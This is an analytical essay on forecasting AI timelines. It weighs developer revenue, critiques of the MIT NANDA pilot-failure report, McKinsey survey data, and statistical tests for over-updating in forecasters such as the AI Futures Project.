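The two routes need different measurements. If a developer halves its prices and customers use twice as much, its revenue stays flat even though people are getting more use out of its models. But the developer has to serve twice the usage with the same revenue.

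### Revenue as a way to date an Automated Coder

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added revenue to their model as a third way to estimate when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, alongside time horizons and coding uplift. They found that the leading developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index, which gives this curve:

expected revenue = current revenue × 10^(index points gained ÷ 15)

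They then guessed how much revenue the leading developer would have when it reached an AC, and used the curve to convert that revenue into an index score. The index was rising about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth if the past relationship holds. They expected revenue growth to slow soon, so their median estimate was five- to sevenfold a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AC corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion. On the tenfold curve, reaching $1 trillion would take another 17.5 index points, or 14 months.

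Now suppose the index keeps rising but revenue stays flat for a year. At the old rate of revenue growth per index point, the company still needs 17.5 more points, so the date moves 12 months later. But the flat year also lowers that rate. If revenue had grown tenfold in each of the two previous years, it has now grown a hundredfold over 45 points, or tenfold per 22.5 points. At that rate the company needs about 26 more points, which takes 21 months, so the date moves 19 months later in all.

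The overall forecast would move less, because the model combines the three methods and coding uplift has the most weight. If revenue had a fifth of the weight, and the flat year cut that method's chance of an AC by the end of 2028 from 70% to 20%, the overall chance would fall by 10 percentage points. (These numbers are also illustrative.) A flat year would also remove one reason for confidence, which is the agreement between the methods. In August, Kokotajlo's median for an AC was November 2027, and he was somewhat surer of it because all three methods gave him nearly the same answer.

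The curve is a poor guide over a few months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 13 points higher than Anthropic's best summer models, so the tenfold curve would put the company's revenue at about $500 billion a year. After a sudden jump in the index, revenue can fall short of the curve for a while even if customers like the new model, because they need time to adopt it and developers can sell only as much as their chips can serve. Lifland and colleagues also warned that their method ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of computing power that serves customers.

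### The report that 95% of pilots fail

The most widely quoted failure rate for company AI projects comes from a report by NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) said that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

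The 95% applies only to tools that a company builds or customizes for a particular task:

| Type of tool | Organizations that investigated it | Piloted it | Successfully implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The 5% success rate for task-specific tools is a share of all organizations, including the 40% that never looked at one. Of the organizations that piloted a task-specific tool, a quarter succeeded, compared with four-fifths of those that piloted a chatbot. Success with a task-specific tool meant that users or executives reported a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. In their summary, however, Challapally and colleagues implied a much higher standard by describing the successful 5% as pilots "extracting millions in value".

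On August 18, 2025, Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune, in *MIT report*, that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. She described the pilots as projects to drive rapid revenue growth, although the report also counted productivity gains as success. According to Sanders, in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*, academics were still asking for a copy of the report days later, while headlines about it became less accurate. Forbes claimed that 95% of enterprise AI fails. Within three days, Fortune was covering the market's reaction in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025).

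Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objected that the report gave the 95% figure in a single sentence without supporting data. BigDATAwire objected that pilots with some benefit but no lasting profit counted as failures. That is a fair criticism of the headline but less so of the table, where a lasting productivity gain was enough to count as a success.

The most damaging criticism, made by Penn (2025) in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, is that the researchers observed projects for only six months. Challapally and colleagues themselves reported that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so many projects that were still under way would have looked like failures.

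The sample was also small. If the 5% comes from the 52 organizations, it represents two or three of them. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The researchers called the figures only "directionally accurate". They also had an interest in the result, because they recommended agents with memory and named NANDA's own framework among the solutions.

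A report like this was likely in mid-2025 whether progress was fast or slow, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Other failure counts and McKinsey's survey

Other estimates differ widely. Fortune cited an S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. The research firm Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, compared the NANDA report with one Wharton published ten weeks later, in which about 75% of companies already saw a positive return. Companies can't have gone from almost always failing with AI to mostly succeeding in ten weeks, so most of the difference must come from definitions and samples.

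A survey that repeats the same questions is more useful. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Some of the results barely changed from the year before:

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI agents, companies with revenue above $1 billion | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling AI agents, smaller companies | About 22% | 22% |
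| Reporting any effect of AI on company earnings | 39% | 37% |
| Attributing at least 5% of earnings to AI and calling its value significant | About 6% | 6% |

The 39% comes from McKinsey's survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), and a fall of two points could be due to chance. The contrast between 40% and 37% is weaker than it looks, because the 40% covers only large companies and the 37% covers companies of all sizes. But it is hard to dismiss entirely, since the 6% should have risen if AI had been adding more to earnings at companies that already benefited.

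Individual gains are much more common. Eight in ten respondents told McKinsey that AI had improved their own productivity. Those gains may not show up in the company's accounts, for instance when employees save time but the company doesn't reorganize its work. Competition can also push companies to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. About one in five respondents said operating costs were limiting their company's use of AI. Companies had also expected too much. In 2025, 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a year later that it had.

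The McKinsey result is modest evidence for a slow effect on the economy, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.3. It is weaker evidence about an AC, which needs one AI company to reorganize its own work. The survey also came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### What the developers are earning

Developers' revenue grew very fast while these failure counts circulated, but growth slowed in the second half of 2026. The figures differ in reliability:

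| Figure | Amount | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in the second quarter | $11.6 billion | Filing with the US securities regulator |
| Anthropic, revenue in the third quarter | $17.0 billion | Filing with the US securities regulator |
| OpenAI, revenue in the third quarter | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, run rate in late September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
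| OpenAI, run rate at the end of September | Close to $50 billion | Its chief financial officer, in an interview |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

The $70 billion figure from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, doesn't fit the others. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives revenue for the quarter, which works out to an average annual rate of $40 billion. At nearly 50% growth a quarter, the annual rate at the end of September would be just under $50 billion, which agrees with the figure from the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar.

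Anthropic's revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Even the third-quarter rate would amount to 4.6-fold growth over a year, slightly below the five- to sevenfold that Lifland and colleagues assumed. OpenAI grew at about the same rate in the third quarter, so the two companies together were still growing nearly as fast as Todd estimates the industry grew in 2025.

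The newest figures are weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported that OpenAI's run rate had barely moved in October and November and was nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. The article's sources largely blamed GPT-6.2's lackluster debut. But OpenAI released the model on November 17, so its debut can explain only the last two weeks of that period.

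Price cuts may explain some of the rest. In October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Customers may also have moved to Anthropic, whose revenue for those months isn't public yet. Two flat months at one company, reported by unnamed sources, justify a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favor of longer timelines.

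### Why pilots can fail while revenue soars

A failure count weights every project equally, while revenue depends most on the customers who spend the most. Suppose 100 companies each spend $100,000 on a pilot. Ninety-five give up, and five increase their spending to $4 million each. The developers' revenue doubles from $10 million to $20 million even though 95% of the pilots failed.

Anthropic's customers do seem to expand in this way. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers as a group, including those who cut back, now spend about nine times as much as before. Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times its revenue in the 12 months before that. If the two measures are comparable, customers it already had a year ago bring in roughly 70% of its revenue. The number of customers worth at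 least $100,000 a year also rose from about 950 to more than 11,900.

Some AI revenue comes from people whose employers' official projects have stalled. Challapally and colleagues found that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, but employees at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work. A corporate lawyer told them that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT. A count of failed projects would include her firm's, even though OpenAI may have gained a subscriber.

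Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) noted that some of Anthropic's sales may come from other developers who buy its models' outputs to train their own. Anthropic is trying to limit this practice, called distillation, and hasn't said how much it earns from it. If the company succeeds, its revenue could fall without any ordinary customer losing interest.

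### What slow adoption says about capability

Fortune and the NANDA researchers both blamed the failures on a "learning gap", but they meant different things by it. Fortune meant that people and organizations didn't know how to use the tools. The researchers meant that most of the tools didn't retain feedback, adapt to a company's work or improve with use, and only this explanation bears on capability.

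The same lawyer liked ChatGPT for first drafts but not for sensitive contracts, because it didn't retain her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. Respondents preferred AI to a junior colleague for quick tasks by 70% to 30%, but 90% preferred a person for projects lasting several weeks. If the report's explanation is right, these failures reflect the same weakness in continual learning that Patel and Newman thought could delay AGI. However, the answers date from the first half of 2025, before agents could handle tasks as long as they can now.

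Organization also matters. MIT Sloan (2026) studied a healthcare organization that now uses 141 AI tools throughout its operations. The researchers attributed success or failure to how well the organization kept its own experts involved in experimenting, not to the technology. This is one organization, but it shows that a failed project elsewhere doesn't necessarily mean the model was too weak.

Companies that have already reorganized their work are therefore a better test of model capability than companies running a pilot. If they try the newest models on long projects and then go back to using people, the models are probably the problem. If a company never got past its own approval process, its failed deployment is almost no evidence about the models.

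### How flat revenue would slow the next models

Flat sales would take some time to reduce the computing power behind new models. OpenAI ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and an operating loss of $10.9 billion for that quarter, so it could cover about three years of losses at the same rate. But it has also committed to about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, it would take in about $200 billion by then. Together with its existing funds, that would cover less than half of the commitment, before any other costs. Investors would have to supply the rest, or OpenAI would have to cut its plans.

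Anthropic could take over some of those plans. It has just raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, and sales that move from one developer to another don't reduce the industry's income. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* pointed out that even a long slowdown at OpenAI wouldn't necessarily mean that chip demand was collapsing. Funding therefore matters mainly for forecasts of 2029 and later, and only if sales weaken across the industry.

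### A definition of "flat"

A usable definition needs a number, a period and more than one company:

> Revenue is flat if the combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grows by less than 10% in each of two consecutive quarters.

Growth of 10% a quarter is less than 1.5-fold a year, compared with an annual pace of nearly fivefold in the third quarter. Two quarters are long enough to smooth out the effect of one unpopular model, and customers switching between the two companies don't affect the combined figure. Anthropic now has to publish results as a listed company, so its figures for the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first of 2027 should both be out by about May 2027. OpenAI has put off going public until 2027, so its revenue figures may still come from unnamed sources.

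A reader should adjust flat revenue for price changes before treating it as evidence about capability. If average prices fall by 30% and revenue doesn't change, customers are using about 43% more. Flat revenue is then much weaker evidence for longer timelines, although AI companies are just as short of money.

Revenue growth can also slow because a company lacks computing power, even when demand is strong. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) predicted that the computing power Anthropic has bought would limit its growth at some point. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power through short-term deals at much higher prices than it pays on long contracts, which it would be unlikely to do if demand were weak. OpenAI, by contrast, cut its prices, which a developer short of capacity has little reason to do. Its flat revenue in the autumn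 therefore looks more like a demand problem than Anthropic's slower growth does.

Suppose that, after both corrections, a half-year of flat revenue has a 5% chance if progress is fast and a 25% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a reader who started with a 50% probability of slow progress would raise it to about 83%. If prices had fallen enough for usage to keep doubling despite flat revenue, the ratio would be close to 1, and the reader would only need to lengthen their timeline by any delay the lost revenue causes.

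## Adding up several signals and checking for one-sided updating

Flat revenue, cancelled leases and a weak flagship model could all occur in the same half-year. A reader who treats them as separate evidence may lengthen a timeline much too far, because one may have caused another. A reader can also go wrong more gradually by accepting every report that fits their view and finding reasons to discount the rest.

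### Counting related signals once

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the signals are independent. If they are related, the second ratio has to allow for the first:

combined ratio = ratio of the first signal × ratio of the second signal, given that the first has already happened

Suppose a revenue slump and a capex cut are each three times as likely if progress is slow as if it is fast. If they were independent, their combined ratio would be 9, which would raise a 50% probability of slow progress to 90%. But companies that earn less buy less computing power. If a cut follows 80% of slumps whether progress is fast or slow, its ratio after a slump is 80 ÷ 80, or 1. The combined ratio is then still 3, and the probability rises only to 75%.

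Many real cases fall in between. If a cut follows 50% of slumps when progress is fast and 75% when it is slow, the cut contributes a factor of 1.5. The combined factor is then 4.5, and the probability of slow progress is about 82%.

Good news overlaps in the same way. Lifland and colleagues reached their November dates by several methods, but their main model and two of the simpler extrapolations start from METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up. Two others use Anthropic's own figures. If something is wrong with the data from that one company, all five dates are wrong together. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano also revised their views largely in response to the same report, so their agreement adds little to it. (Christiano may know more than the others, since he sits on OpenAI's board.)

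Readers can also give small signals too much weight. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is weak evidence. Ten independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each multiply to about 2.6, which moves a reader from 50% to 72%. A reader who treats each one as 1.3 ends up at 93%.

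### Why a forecaster can't expect to move one way

A forecaster's probability today should already reflect the news they expect. Someone at 50% who is sure that next month's reports will move them to 40% should say 40% now. The probabilities they might hold after the next report, weighted by how likely each is, have to average to the probability they hold today.

This rule allows many small moves in one direction and a rare large one in the other. A forecaster at 50% might see a 4% chance each quarter of a breakthrough that would take them to 90%. To balance that, they should drop to about 48.3% in a quarter without one. They would lengthen their timeline in 24 quarters out of 25 without being biased, so counting the direction of revisions isn't enough to show bias.

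Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test. They measure how much a forecaster's probability p has moved by adding up the squares of its changes, and how uncertain the forecaster is by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. For anyone who updates correctly:

expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The proof starts with a single step, where the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1) × (p − next p). Since a forecaster can't expect their probability to rise or fall, the second factor averages zero, and so does the product.

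| Path of the forecast | Sum of squared changes | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 50, 30, 50% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 40, 50, 60, 70% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The first forecaster changed their mind four times and ended no more certain than they began. The second moved the same way every time and passes the test exactly, so moving steadily in one direction doesn't by itself prove bias. The expression above is also zero for any step that starts at 50%, so the test would not catch someone who went from 50% to 75% on every question.

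A single short record almost never fails this test. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest proof requires a total movement above 5 to rule out correct updating with 95% confidence, though their simulations suggest that about 1.31 would be enough. Each move between 50% and 30% adds 0.04, so the first forecaster would need 33 moves to reach even 1.31. Published dates are even harder to test. Any series of expected values could come from a rational forecaster, because nothing limits how large the surprises can be, and a series of median years has much the same problem.

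Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that forecasts moved about 20% more than the gain in certainty justified. Regular forecasters in that group were therefore more prone to changing their forecasts too much than too little. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

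The AI Futures Project has published more revisions than most forecasters, and it usually gives its reasons. In 2025 it moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times.

| Update | What changed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The model's median for full coding automation went from 2027–2028 to 2032 | A better model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster time horizons, plus a lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
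| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Lifland from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The one large delay, in December, came mostly from improvements to the AI Futures Project's own model, which the project said had changed its views more than new evidence had. The April and November revisions rested mainly on evidence. The December change therefore doesn't show that AI had slowed down by several years, though Kokotajlo did also think that events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

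Finding an error in a model is still a reason to change a forecast, but a forecaster who keeps finding errors that push the same way should expect the next one to do so too, and adjust before finding it. Lifland tried this with his forecast for superhuman coding. His own median had been 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, and the new model made him glad he had added the extra time. He then set his median at mid-2032, later than the new model's late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes. Within a year, the evidence had led him to move his forecast earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong and could not reach a strong conclusion.

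Kokotajlo had the opposite experience in December. He felt that full coding automation was at most five years away, but he mostly followed the model and lengthened his timeline.

The movement test needs probabilities for a fixed date. Rough estimates of Kokotajlo's probability of an Automated Coder by mid-2028 could be 55% in April 2025, 35% in December 2025, and 50%, 60% and 75% in April, August and November 2026. Only the 50% follows directly from a published median, and the others are guesses that fit his dates. On these numbers, his movement was 0.095 and his uncertainty fell by 0.06. The excess movement comes from the drop to 35% and the return to 50%, and it is far too small to show that he updates badly.

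In July 2026, a preliminary analysis by the AI Futures Project also raised the project's grade for *AI 2027* from 65% of the scenario's pace to about 75%. Some forecasts change without any news. A commenter on the project's April update gave early 2031 as the median for full automation of AI research, then moved it slightly later after thinking more carefully, and admitted that these views weren't very stable.

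### What the 2034 date referred to

Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* on October 12 that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. The body of the article gives dates for two other milestones, the early 2030s for autonomous coding and about 2034 for superintelligence. The headline's 2034 was therefore a date for superintelligence, which is much more demanding than most definitions of AGI.

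The starting date was wrong too, since Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. The "early 2030s" also fits the model and Lifland's median better than Kokotajlo's median of late 2029. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the project corrected such coverage in January 2026 and said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

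By October, Kokotajlo had twice moved his date for an Automated Coder earlier. A reader who lengthened their timeline in January and again in October counted the same revision twice, the second time after he had reversed it.

Much of the article's other evidence was just as old. Voss cited a 2024 remark by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, a January 2025 criticism by Gary Marcus, a March 2025 survey of AI researchers and a December 2025 prediction by the hardware researcher Tim Dettmers. Each may have deserved some weight when it first appeared, but none was new in October 2026.

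### The charge that bad news gets explained away

In December 2025, Yarrow Bouchard accused the effective altruism movement, which funds and staffs much of AI safety work, of ignoring warnings that AGI was not close. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard predicted two ways the movement would evade the evidence. One was to reinterpret it until the forecast seemed correct, as the essay said the futurist Ray Kurzweil had done. The other was to move the date back each year, as Elon Musk had done with self-driving Teslas for about seven years.

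Bouchard gave an example of the first evasion in advance, the claim that AI would have been on schedule if safety measures had not held it back. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast allows that excuse because the forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

On the second evasion, Bouchard thought there was no easy way to tell a reasonable postponement from the same mistake made over and over. A calculation helps. If a forecaster always says that the median is a fixed number of years away, and is right about the odds, then:

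chance that the event still hasn't happened = ½^(years waited ÷ years to the median)

If someone says "about a year away" for seven years and their odds are right, the chance that the predicted AI still hasn't arrived is less than 1%. If they say "about five years away" for seven years, the chance is about 38%. A short forecast can therefore be discredited quickly, while a ten-year forecast that slips by one year each year has hardly been tested.

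The essay's best evidence was that the date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, the passage of time alone would explain one of those three years. The other two suggest that forecasters saw disappointing news or had been overconfident. Bouchard noted that if the date kept slipping three years every year, it would reach 2057 by 2033, and agreed that this extrapolation was ridiculous.

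The charge that forecasters just keep postponing their dates fits 2025 better than 2026. The AI Futures Project postponed its dates, but brought them forward in April because of new data. Some of the warnings also look weaker now. Bouchard wrote that generative AI could do little of financial value for companies, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue later grew past $17 billion. Ord's warning about reinforcement learning remains unresolved.

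### The charge that good news came too late

Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint after METR's report. He thought the forecasters who shortened their timelines in November were mostly correcting an earlier failure to update. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argued that a major revision now was probably wise, but that needing one meant the forecaster had made a mistake earlier. He had expected much of what METR found and made only minor changes himself.

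A large revision doesn't always reveal a mistake. Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied, and events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance will happen about one time in 25. But METR's own staff and Greenblatt had also expected a much smaller speed-up, and when several forecasters miss in the same direction, a shared assumption is a more likely cause than bad luck. Anthropic had also already published a higher estimate in September.

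How much a reader should have updated in November depends on what evidence they had already counted. METR drew much of its evidence from Anthropic, so a reader who had accepted the company's estimate learned mainly that outsiders found it credible. The report was far more informative for a reader who had ignored the estimate. Both could end up at about the same probability, though only the second would have made a large update.

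### Todd's scores

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of results and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

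| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% horizon, most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, Todd's forecast | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined OpenAI and Anthropic annualized revenue, superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
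| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | OpenAI reported a solution in September 2026 |

Company leaders were the main group that erred the other way, and only slightly. Todd found that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. If Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI in about two years also takes one to three times as long, the range is early 2027 to early 2031. This is only a rough guide, because the rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

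The misses are less independent than they look in a table. The faster trend that began in 2024 continued, which Todd had only partly expected, and it raised scores in coding and mathematics as well as time horizons. So the record is closer to one or two large errors than to five separate ones.

The questions also tend to cover things that are easy to measure. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Naam could add that nobody asked the panels how long a real research task at OpenAI would be. The scores are good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but weaker evidence about the automation of research.

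They are also a reason to correct a forecast only once. Todd had moved to the faster trend by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A forecaster who has made that change and then moves the forecast years earlier because "everyone underestimates AI" is correcting the same error twice.

### Selection, incentives and social pressure

People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on its risks, so agreement within AI safety groups is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random. The groups are also small. Mother Jones pointed out that Cotra and Christiano, two of the most quoted people in November, are married to each other. Critics also questioned how well METR can check Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. AI companies raise money on the promise of fast progress, so they have reason to make optimistic claims whether or not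 the claims are true.

Pressure in the other direction is at least as common outside those groups. An academic risks looking foolish by predicting superintelligence within three years, but risks little by predicting ordinary progress. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that later occurred, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Writers who have argued for years that AI will stall have reputations to protect, as do those who have warned of an intelligence explosion.

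A speaker's motives are a reason to bring a likelihood ratio closer to 1, since an interested party might make the claim whether or not it is true, but they aren't a reason to reverse it. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to company researchers who expect automated research soon, and argues that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one arriving by then. Statements that go against someone's interest or past position deserve more weight. Examples are Kokotajlo's shift to later dates in December 2025 and the 2026 shift toward shorter timelines by Patel, who had stressed the limits of language models.

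So far, the evidence supports the charge of reacting too slowly to good news more than the charge of ignoring bad news. But it covers less than two years of unusually fast progress, and a stall in 2027 would test the safety community on the point Bouchard raised.

Individuals can check themselves for the same fault, but most can't collect enough data for a statistical test. Augenblick and Rabin advise using theirs only when the total movement reaches about 3. With monthly changes of five percentage points, that takes 1,200 changes, or 20 questions followed for five years, which is feasible for a panel. A simpler check is to ask how much weight the opposite result would have received. Someone who dismissed GPT-5's modest scores in 2025 as just one company's release should be equally cautious about Claude Fable 5.2's five-point record. Someone who lengthened their timeline because of GPT-5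 should be willing to shorten it now.
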